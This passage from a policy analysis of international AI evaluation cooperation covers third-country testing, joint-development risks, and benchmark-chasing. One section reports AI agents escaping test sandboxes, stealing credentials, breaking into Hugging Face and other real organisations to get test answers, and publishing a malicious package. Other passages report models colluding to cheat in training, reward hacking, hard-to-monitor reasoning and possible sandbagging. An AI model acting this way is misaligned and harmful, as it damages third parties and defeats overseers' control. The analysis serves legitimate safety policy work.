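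Comparing reviews is a modest form of exchange. American officials could explain which dangers they test for, who does the testing and how long it takes, without giving China any test questions or access to models. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, not collaboration. A Chinese developer would learn very little from it about how to improve a model. It might affect the release of models if either government learned of a check it had missed and required its own companies to carry it out.

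There appears to be no public account of what the November talks produced. In late October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. But the AI talks were still pending on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither side had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is too early to count the dialogue as evaluation cooperation, let alone credit it with any effect on AI progress.

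Going further would be hard for both governments. In the tests of o1, American intelligence and security officials read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts, and a Chinese developer would have to expect them to read transcripts of its own model too. An American developer would have the same worry about Chinese testers. China's ministries have also proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, although they say normal international exchange could continue.

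### A third country as tester

If neither the United States nor China will open its models to the other, a third country could test them instead. In September 2026, Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told the news site ZDNet Korea that the institute would volunteer if the two countries needed a third country's evaluation (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*).

Kim called this a hope and a premature scenario. To take on the role, Korea would need frontier AI technology and strong testing skills, and Kim's institute has spent the past two years trying to catch up with its British counterpart. In August, Korea had told the British coordinators of the international network that it would actively participate in a joint evaluation system if all the national institutes were involved.

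Nobody has set out a procedure, but one is easy to imagine. Washington and Beijing would first agree on a danger to test for and a limit that no released model should cross. An American company would give the Korean testers temporary access to its model. The testers would run their own private questions and tell both governments only whether the model had stayed below the limit. A Chinese company would go through the same process. Neither government would see the other country's model, or the questions and transcripts from its test.

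Reporting only whether a model crossed a limit would address most of each side's worries about a direct exchange, since a yes or no gives a rival even less information than a pass rate. The result could still affect release if both governments had agreed to hold back any model that crossed the limit.

But both would have to trust the tester. South Korea is a military ally of the United States, so China might doubt its neutrality. South Korea also has its own AI companies, and either power might worry that what the testers learned would reach those companies and help the country gain on the leaders, which neither side intended. The testers would also need a way to check that the model they received was the one the company actually used. And if they weren't skilled enough to bring out a model's full abilities, they could clear a dangerous one by mistake. A group of testers from several countries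 might ease the worries about neutrality and leaks, but it would give more people access to the model.

Third-country testing would ask much more of the United States and China than anything they have agreed so far. The exchanges to date, including those still at the planning stage, are as follows:

| Exercise or agreement | What crossed a border, or would | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| US-UK test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | British access to an unreleased American model; methods; findings | Days of access; British biology results; whether the institutes exchanged private tasks or transcripts |
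| US-UK test of o1, 2024 | British access to an unreleased American model; methods; findings; British testing software | Days of access; British biology results; whether the institutes exchanged private tasks or transcripts |
| Network pilot, 2024 | Code, output logs, transcripts, prompting methods and scores for an open model | The full logs and transcripts |
| Network exercises, 2025 | Methods and findings; in the multilingual test, also translated prompts, raw answers and marking guides | Which scores belong to which model in the multilingual test |
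| Network best practice document, 2026 | General advice on choosing tests, elicitation and keeping records | Nothing: the whole document is public |
| Japan-South Korea workshop, October 2026 | Presentations on benchmarks, red-teaming and multilingual testing | Details of the Korean red-teaming work; any plans for joint tests |
| UK-Canada partnership, October 2026 | Planned: information on capabilities, risks and methods. Under discussion: staff exchanges and coordinated tests | Any reports sent through Five Eyes channels |
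| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Planned: a comparison of how each side reviews models before deployment; warnings of incidents | The outcome of the November talks; who staffs the incident channel |

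## How do the risks differ from those of building AI together?

Countries that build a model together gain a new model and people who know how to build the next one, while countries that only test models together gain some knowledge but no new model. An argument against building AI with a rival therefore does not necessarily apply to testing AI with one.

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance the global AI frontier, or it could help the rival more than one's own side. It could reveal secrets about other strategic technology, such as weapons or power grids. It could also let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software or by misusing shared computers. They assess only safety research, but the list also applies to joint development if one asks what each partner gains.

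### What changes hands

Partners who build a model together share training code, data, computing power and, eventually, the model's weights. They also share working knowledge, such as which experiments failed and how to keep thousands of chips running when some break. Joint testing involves sharing tasks, testing software, temporary access to the model and scores.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, country B's best model went from 80 to 85 after the joint test, while country A's stayed at 100. Suppose the two countries had instead pooled their chips and staff to train a new model that scored 105. The frontier would have risen by 5 points and B's best model by 25, and A's lead would have disappeared.

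B's gain would also last longer, because A couldn't take back B's copy of the weights and B's engineers would use what they had learned on their next model. By contrast, a set of test questions loses most of its value to B once B's model answers nearly all of them correctly.

The partners could keep the weights on a guarded server where both could use the model but neither could copy the weights. That wouldn't stop the engineers from learning, and it might not protect the model from distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models this way. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

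Joint tests also carry a risk of distillation, because testers see a model's output, sometimes from a version without its usual safeguards. But a test produces far fewer answers than months of ordinary use, and the developer can limit and record the testers' requests. If the developer is about to release the model, the testers get a head start of only a few weeks.

### What joint development has done so far

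The best-known example in AI software is Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Bill Gates set up in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He solved a problem that had limited the size of neural networks. These networks process data in layers, and more layers should allow more complex processing. Beyond a certain depth, however, adding layers made networks worse, even on the examples used to train them. A deeper network could match a shallower one if its extra layers passed the data on unchanged, but training did not produce that solution.

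The team added a shortcut around each small group of layers. If x is the group's input and F(x) is what its layers compute, the group's output becomes:

output = x + F(x)

In a residual network, a group of layers with nothing useful to add only needs an F(x) close to zero, which training can achieve by shrinking the weights. The team trained a 152-layer network this way, and modern language models still use such shortcut connections. Bucknall and colleagues credit the design with greatly advancing the frontier of deep learning.

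The team published its method, so developers everywhere benefited. But the frontier might not have stalled without the laboratory. Researchers in Switzerland had published a related design, the highway network, earlier the same year, so someone else might well have found the simpler version soon.

The laboratory also trained people. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese company that develops open models. Kaiming He, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, went to Facebook, and his three co-authors went to Chinese companies. The laboratory therefore probably helped China catch up as well as advancing the frontier. But it belonged to one American company, so it is an imperfect guide to what two governments would achieve together.

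Joint ventures in other industries had a similar effect. American firms set them up to reach Chinese customers and hire Chinese engineers, and in some industries China required a local partner. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that these ventures gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost, with semiconductors as the prime example. In a joint venture, the partner's staff do the work themselves for years, whereas visiting testers spend a few weeks with a finished model and see very little of how its developers built it.

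Some cooperation on AI research happens without any agreement between governments. American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. By 2017 China had overtaken Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, although most such papers had no foreign co-author. A government that refused a joint test to keep knowledge from a rival would not reduce this much larger exchange between researchers.

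### Would a shared laboratory be faster?

The proposed shared facilities would involve governments in AI development more directly. The United Nations' advisory body on AI has called for shared AI infrastructure or for ways to spread access to existing infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international computing cluster for safety research. The argument for it is economy of scale, since some safety research needs very large models, which few universities can afford to run. Countries have pooled money before for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and for the International Space Station.

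More computing power would let safety researchers work faster. But the same chips could train more capable models, so the partners would need rules about their use and a way to enforce them. Sharing a cluster would help with enforcement, because partners would be more likely to notice a secret project there than in a rival's own data centre.

Large international projects can also be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that China, Russia, the United States and others are building in France, was nine years behind schedule by 2024. Operations were due to start in 2034 and energy-producing reactions in 2039, and private fusion companies were on track to overtake it. A shared AI laboratory with similar delays would do little to advance the frontier if companies kept working at their present pace.

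Some advocates of a shared laboratory want it because it could slow AI progress. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on such work everywhere else. Most of the slowdown would come from the moratorium, because opening the same laboratory without one would add another developer competing to build advanced AI.

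Joint development can advance the frontier, barely affect it, or hold it back, depending on what happens to everyone outside the project. Its effect on a rival's position is easier to predict. If the leading country shares its methods and weights with a country that is behind, that country will almost certainly catch up to some degree.

### Why testing is still harder than verification

Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluation as harder for rivals to cooperate on than verification or shared protocols. This may seem odd, since joint testing looks less risky than joint development.

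When rivals verify a claim, they can agree in advance on what the inspectors will learn. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An evaluation of a model's capabilities is more open-ended because it is meant to find out what the model can do, and nobody can promise in advance that the results will contain nothing useful to a rival.

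A rival could learn from a test's methods as well as its results. Some tests come with instructions for getting a model's best performance, and these may work just as well outside the test. A good test of a dangerous capability could also guide a developer who wanted to build that capability, because it shows whether each new version is getting closer.

Tests can also give away secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To judge whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the examiners need to know which answers would work. A rival could learn from their questions which steps they consider difficult, and from their marking guide how to solve them. A realistic test of attacks on a country's power grid could reveal the grid's weak points. Joint testing can carry more of this risk than joint development, because two countries can train a general-purpose model on ordinary text and code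 without discussing nerve agents.

Testers can protect such secrets by making the test less realistic. CSIS argues that safe tests can't and shouldn't perfectly reproduce classified networks, military systems or advanced laboratories, and that testers should therefore state the limits of their results. Rivals can also test for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased content. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure computing environments that keep the test data private. These could let an institute test a foreign model without handing over its test questions.

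Bucknall and colleagues give the following ratings and reasons for the four areas of safety work. "Infrastructure" covers anything from testing software to a computing cluster.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping a rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposing other secrets | Sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and doesn't improve it | Minimal: the parties can limit it to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: checks built into hardware may require details of that hardware | Minimal to moderate: a rival could hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
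| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the parties can keep to what they all know | Minimal: the parties can leave out security matters | Minimal: the work doesn't touch AI systems, though states may bend standards to their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: it is useful for capability research but not critical | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use it too, but partners might notice | Moderate: it may reveal how existing national systems work | Moderate: a partner could divert computing power or insert a backdoor |
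| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate: it may involve elicitation, which matters little next to work aimed at improving models | Minimal to moderate: a rival may learn elicitation techniques | Moderate: tests of weapons or cyber capabilities draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: access to a model creates openings, but a rival would probably not go completely unnoticed |

Evaluation rates one step worse than verification on each of the first three risks and the same on the fourth. The difference on the risk of advancing the frontier matters little, since the stated reason is elicitation, whose effect is rated as minimal in the table compared with work aimed at improving models. The other two differences matter more to a government dealing with a rival, because they concern what the rival might learn, and exposure of secrets is the only risk on which evaluation rates as high as "moderate".

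A single rating for each area hides large differences within it. Software that runs tests, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, contains no military secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could probably cooperate on such software without the risks of sharing test methods. Two countries could use the same program to run and score tests while each wrote its own questions in private.

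The ratings are also judgements, not based on numbers or probabilities. Readers can't convert "minimal to moderate" into the number of months a rival would gain, or add up a row to get a total risk. Bucknall and colleagues leave weighing the benefits to future research. Protocols are rated safest largely because they involve sharing so little, and for the same reason they may achieve less than a joint test that finds a dangerous flaw. The researchers point out that the ranking doesn't mean rivals should avoid cooperating on evaluation.

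### The test environments that leaked

The last column of the table covers people who mean harm. In joint development, a hostile partner could plant a backdoor in the training code or slip harmful examples into the data, and the damage could end up in every copy of the finished model. In a joint test, the partner could try to steal the model or tamper with the testing software. In the summer of 2026, however, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had themselves caused harm during tests, with no hostile partner involved.

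The break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyber attacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get out, then moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with an internet connection.

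The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its database. They also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services. Nobody had asked them to leave the test environment, and OpenAI attributes their behaviour to an extreme focus on solving the test.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, across three separate incidents, models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The runs involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Anthropic. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have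 access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. It continued even after identifying the company as real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped by itself after determining that the target was real.

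A cross-border test also went wrong. The British institute, AISI, had given agents internet access to make a cyber test more realistic. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions in tests involving real outside systems. AISI acknowledges in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. Because a British government body was running American companies' models, this is the closest case to the joint tests that governments are now discussing.

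Together the cases suggest that a foreign tester needs security as good as the developer's. Testers often run a model without its usual safeguards, which makes the test environment one of the more dangerous places for a capable model. Anthropic now wants outside testers to meet the same monitoring and protection standards as its own systems. A government that lends a model to another country's institute would have to inspect the institute's computers, and the institute may regard those as secret.

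Two organisations can also each believe that the other has secured the test environment. Anthropic and Irregular were business partners with every reason to talk openly, but they still misunderstood each other about something as basic as internet access. Officials from rival countries would have less contact and more to hide. They could at least agree in writing who controls the network, who watches the agents and who can stop the test.

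Watching a test requires more than reading a sample of the records afterwards. With six bad runs out of 141,006, someone who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, and the company didn't find it until late July. The organisations that had been broken into hadn't noticed either. This casts some doubt on the view that misuse of a joint test would probably be detected, although that view concerned hostile people rather than wayward agents.

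A break-in during a joint test could also look like an attack. If AI agents at a Chinese institute broke into an American hospital, American investigators would first see an intrusion from China. They might not believe it was an accident, particularly if the institute refused to show them its records. Joint tests also raise legal problems, because a test in one country can harm people in another. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their agents affected any organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations, although legal experts have questioned whether the EU's AI law, which exempts research, covers what happened.

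None of this makes testing riskier than development in general. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI's models misbehaved during training weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, using shared systems to coordinate and cheat on tasks that had accidentally been made impossible. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training, but the models rebuilt their communication channel within days. A joint training project would face the same danger for months, with the partners' own systems within the models' reach.

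The accidents also slowed work somewhat. OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it repaired the flaws. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only around the end of September, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. But a pause in outside testing doesn't necessarily slow AI development. If a company keeps training and releasing models in the meantime, the main result is that governments know less about them.

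Rivals would find it easier to agree on a warning system than on a joint test. The incident channel that the United States has proposed to China is essentially a protocol, so neither side would have to open a model to the other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries wouldn't need strategic trust first, only to recognize that both are vulnerable. Agreed contacts and categories of incident could help each side find out quickly whether an intrusion was deliberate. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also thought the system was easily achievable, but he questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively and expected it to do little to reduce competition. Earlier direct lines haven't always worked. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, apparently by accident, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese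 counterparts.

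## Do shared tests become targets that speed up progress?

A test can affect what developers do next, even though taking it doesn't change the model. Companies may work to raise their scores on a hard, well-known test, and if a computer does the scoring, they may train their models on it directly. Cooperation on evaluation could therefore speed up AI progress indirectly if it produced more such tests or made them more prestigious.

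Bucknall and colleagues call this pursuit of higher scores "benchmark-chasing". It usually begins when researchers publish a test on which even the best models score only a few percent. Low scores leave companies plenty of room to show improvement, so they start reporting their results. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, lists about 40 test scores, most of them next to those of earlier or rival models. A company's team reads the failed attempts, looks for common causes and collects training data to address them. The next model scores higher, and rivals respond. Eventually most leading models score near the top, and someone publishes a harder test.

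The effect on capability depends on how the team raised the score. If a mathematics test shows that a model makes mistakes in long calculations, and the developers train it to check its work, it will probably improve at accounting too. If they train it on near-copies of the test questions, little may improve except the score. Even a real gain can slow progress elsewhere, because the researchers would otherwise have worked on another weakness.

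### One coding task, used twice

A test can speed up progress more directly if a developer reuses it as a training environment, where a model practises a task and an automatic grader scores its attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and specialised start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, explain that the same task and grader can be used for training or benchmarking. One of their examples is fixing a bug in a piece of software, which is the format of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

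Suppose a billing program charges customers twice if they cancel on the last day of the month. An institute saves a copy of the faulty program and writes an instruction to fix it and twelve automatic checks. Eleven of the checks already pass, and the twelfth fails until the bug is fixed. To evaluate a model, the institute gives it an isolated copy of the program, lets it edit the code, then runs the checks. The model gets 1 if all twelve pass and 0 otherwise. The institute records the score and deletes the copy.

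A developer with the same files can have its model attempt the task 16 times. Suppose four attempts succeed. A common training method called GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. After training on thousands of similar tasks, the model may fix most bugs of this kind.

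If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and they reported that a developer might discard a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%. A test whose tasks no model can solve is therefore a poor training environment at first. Once the leading model has mastered a test, training on it no longer helps the leader, but it could still help a rival whose model solves a third of the tasks. So old public tests may be more useful to countries that are catching up than to those at the frontier.

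Graders written for testing can also be too weak for training. Over thousands of attempts, a model is likely to find any shortcut, such as looking up a later version of the program that already contains the bug fix. The interviewees consistently named this problem, known as reward hacking, as a top concern.

### Tests that researchers have trained on

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a model directly on tasks from MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions that measures how well AI agents build machine-learning models. They used the benchmark's own grader to reward Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 12 of the competitions. Training generally took one to three days per task on eight chips. The small model then beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had only prompts and tools to help it, by an average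 of 22%. On a leaf-identification task, its error fell from 0.884 to 0.124, while Claude's was 0.436.

This doesn't show that the small model became a better engineer in general, because Yang and colleagues trained it separately for each task and reported the best of 128 attempts. In one run, where the task was to find the emotional phrase in a tweet, the model learned to skip machine learning. It wrote the scoring formula into its program and searched for the phrase that would score best.

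Later work examines whether training on some tasks improves performance on others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained two small models on five established test environments, including a simulated web shop and a simulated household. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) divided the tasks from one simulated business into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. It trained GLM 4.6, a large Chinese open model, on the first group and checked for gains on both the test tasks and outside benchmarks. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games, was designed for both training and testing.

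Testing software makes it easy to switch from testing a model to training it. According to AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators*, a program called Harbor can run an agent on a task, record the run and check the result without training anything, and the same task can be used for training later. AI Engineer's *RL Environments at Scale*, which summarises a talk by Will Brown, describes a single reusable environment for evaluation, synthetic data and training. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has offered bounties for versions of prominent benchmarks.

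Most of this evidence comes from researchers working with open models. The leading companies don't publish their training tasks, so outsiders can't tell how many come from public tests.

### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, when most models solved about 2% of the problems. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25%, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

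Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see both the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50 then in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch also said at the time that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

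A company can keep that promise and still benefit from access. It can run each experimental model on the problems and keep the changes to its training methods that raise the score. A rival that receives only an occasional score for a finished model can't do this.

In the first independent test, in April 2025, Epoch AI found that o3 did worse than OpenAI had announced, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons that don't involve cheating. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better software around the model, and the two organisations tested on different selections of problems.

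Tier 4, a later set of 50 exceptionally hard problems, provides better evidence. Two of the problems are public. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch held back the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 held back. If access had made no difference, the expected number would have been about three. Eight problems are too few to prove much, but they give no sign that the model had memorised solutions.

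Anthropic's results are stronger evidence, because the company had no access at all. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's models rose from below 10% to 88% on Tier 4 within months. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems now in the set.

| Model | Could its developer see private problems? | Tier 4 score |
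|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Yes, 28 of 48 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, some | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, some | 97.6% |

Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. A model that had solved a faulty problem correctly might have received no credit. But even if GPT-5 Pro had solved all 12 corrected problems in addition to the six it solved in a single run, it would have scored only about 44% on the new version.

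The models also solved far more problems than their predecessors could have with more attempts. After GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that all models to date had together solved 57% of the problems across all their runs. Epoch guessed that running those models repeatedly would leave the total below 70%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the main part of the benchmark.

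So access to the problems wasn't necessary for rapid progress on them, though it may have helped OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether FrontierMath's fame led both companies to work more on mathematics. They had other reasons to do so, since computers can easily check many mathematical answers.

Epoch AI has also built a benchmark from problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. According to its *About FrontierMath*, a computer can check a proposed solution, so people don't need to read each AI-generated proof. The problems also have no known answers that could leak. Optimizing for this benchmark would be hard to distinguish from making real progress in mathematics, because every point gained is a new result.

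### From 2.5% to 41.3% on paid work

Unlike FrontierMath, the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has no automatic grader. It consists of 240 projects that human professionals had completed, in fields such as product design, architecture and game development. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

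In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private, or about six. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, or 95, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The model's immediate predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%.

This rise probably had a broader cause than an effort to do well on the index, though Anthropic includes the index in its published comparisons. Fable 5.2 also beat Fable 5.1 on the other tests in the same table. Its score rose from 31.4% to 51.4% on business workflows and from 27.6% to 64.9% on simulated robotics. Gains on so many tests at once are more likely to come from a common cause, such as more computing power or better training methods, than from a separate effort to improve on each test.

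The index was also hard to practise on. Human evaluators had to inspect every result, because automatic systems in 2025 couldn't judge such varied work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed marking rubrics, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards. Even if someone had leaked the projects, a company couldn't have run millions of scored attempts on them.

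A company could still have copied the index's method without seeing its private projects. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for a sample of past work, so a company could have bought thousands of similar projects cheaply. If a company did so because the index had exposed a weakness, the index sped up progress.

No published study appears to have isolated a benchmark's effect on research effort. Researchers could test for one by collecting two similar sets of freelance projects, publishing scores for one set and keeping the other's existence secret. If scores rose by 39 points on the published set and 30 on the secret one, the nine-point gap would suggest that developers had aimed at the published test. Equal gains would indicate that publication had no measurable effect on the score. The experiment still couldn't show whether the extra effort came at the expense of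 other work, or whether the published score had led companies to work harder on freelance tasks in general.

### Are laboratories short of tests?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to build capability benchmarks. Critics say that a test of how well AI does machine-learning research is of little use to legislators, but helps anyone trying to automate that research find their model's weaknesses. Defenders reply that the big laboratories already have plenty of tests, so a public one mainly informs everybody else. They also say that governments can't set capability thresholds without a way to measure capability, and that people who dismiss AI as a fad may need to see a clear result before they support any restriction.

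The defenders are right that laboratories have their own tests. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes scores on internal tests of design, data science and database work. But OpenAI also paid for 300 problems from outside mathematicians and then commissioned harder ones, so its own tests evidently didn't cover everything it wanted to test.

Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck for improving capabilities, and their interviews suggest that laboratories lack good training material. An employee of one start-up estimated that customers asked for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. The critics' worry therefore applies most to tests that come with tasks and a reliable automatic grader. A published score is much less useful for training, although it may still affect investment.

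### Leaked answers and secret questions

Some gains in test scores don't reflect real progress, because the model's training data included the questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen unintentionally, since developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet.

OpenAI's cyber tests show how large the effect could be. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that these older flaws might have appeared in the models' training data, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. Contamination could explain much of the drop, but the newer flaws may simply have been harder to exploit. Either way, Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol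 on the newer flaws, so its improvement over Sol was real.

The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. The Remote Labor Index has 230 private projects, and only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public. Secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to use the test as a training environment.

But keeping problems private makes mistakes harder to find. FrontierMath had been in use for a year and a half before Epoch published its major correction, and outside mathematicians couldn't check problems they weren't allowed to see. Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, has doubted whether its privacy is worth the "roundabout efforts" needed to explain results to the public.

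### Could chasing a safety score be useful?

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that benchmark-chasing could do some good if the test mainly measures safety. Companies competing to have the model with the strongest safeguards would put more work into them. But this helps only if the score measures something other than general ability.

Richard Ren and colleagues examined this problem in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked how closely various safety tests tracked it. Some tracked it very closely, including TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A model that knows more tends to get more of those questions right. Resistance to jailbreaks was much less closely related to capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

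A company could therefore raise some "safety" scores just by building a more capable model. If several governments made such a test a shared target, they would be encouraging capability work labelled as safety work. They could check for this beforehand by comparing many models' scores on a proposed test with their scores on general benchmarks. If the scores were strongly correlated, the test could still be useful for finding faults, but it would be a poor target.

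Newer results from OpenAI show why a single safety target isn't enough. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra was also the more capable attacker, so here behaviour and capability improved together. But the gain in capability also made safety work harder. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which it attributed partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

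OpenAI also designed both the test and the training. A perfect score may mean that Astra has learned to respect limits in general, or only in situations like those in the test. Outside testers with private tasks would be better able to tell which.

### What cooperation adds

Countries that work together can write more tests than any of them could alone, but far fewer than laboratories buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a training task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and, rarely, $20,000. Even at $20,000 each, replacing all 47 of the British institute's cyber tasks from 2024 would cost less than $1 million. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. A shared set of ordinary coding tasks is therefore unlikely to advance frontier capabilities. Tasks that draw on rare or secret knowledge could have more effect, because companies can't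 easily buy them.

A country that is catching up could gain more, as country B did in the invented example when it trained on a grader from A's institute. Yang and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible that B's model would improve on the same tasks, but the model might improve much less at anything else. Full transcripts of A's model succeeding could help B more than the tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories tend to prefer training on examples of good work, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

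Official backing could also make a test more prestigious. A company has more reason to do well on a test that ten governments recognise than on one from a university group, especially if a good result makes it easier to sell abroad. Governments might want that incentive for a safety test. But if a test is tied to a capability threshold, a high score could bring delays or extra precautions, so a developer might prefer its model to do badly, and the testers would have to watch for hidden ability.

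Cooperation can make it easier or harder to keep test questions secret. Each institute could write its own private questions to a common standard, so that a leak from one would spoil only part of the test. If a model did much better on one institute's questions than on the others', those questions might have leaked. Sharing every question with every partner would make leaks more likely, because each additional copy could reach a developer.

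Even running a secret test can expose its questions, since testers have to send them to the model. When Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with published weights, it used Fireworks, a separate hosting company, "for data security". Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. With a closed model, testers would have to send their questions to the developer's own servers or persuade the developer to let the model run elsewhere. They could instead publish the questions after each joint test, but they would have to pay experts to write a new set for the next one.

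## Can ways of getting the best out of a model help a rival?

Partners in a joint test may learn from each other how to make a model do well, even if the questions stay secret. This is one of two worries that Bucknall and colleagues have about sharing test methods with a rival. The other is that a precise measure of a dangerous ability could guide someone who wants to build it.

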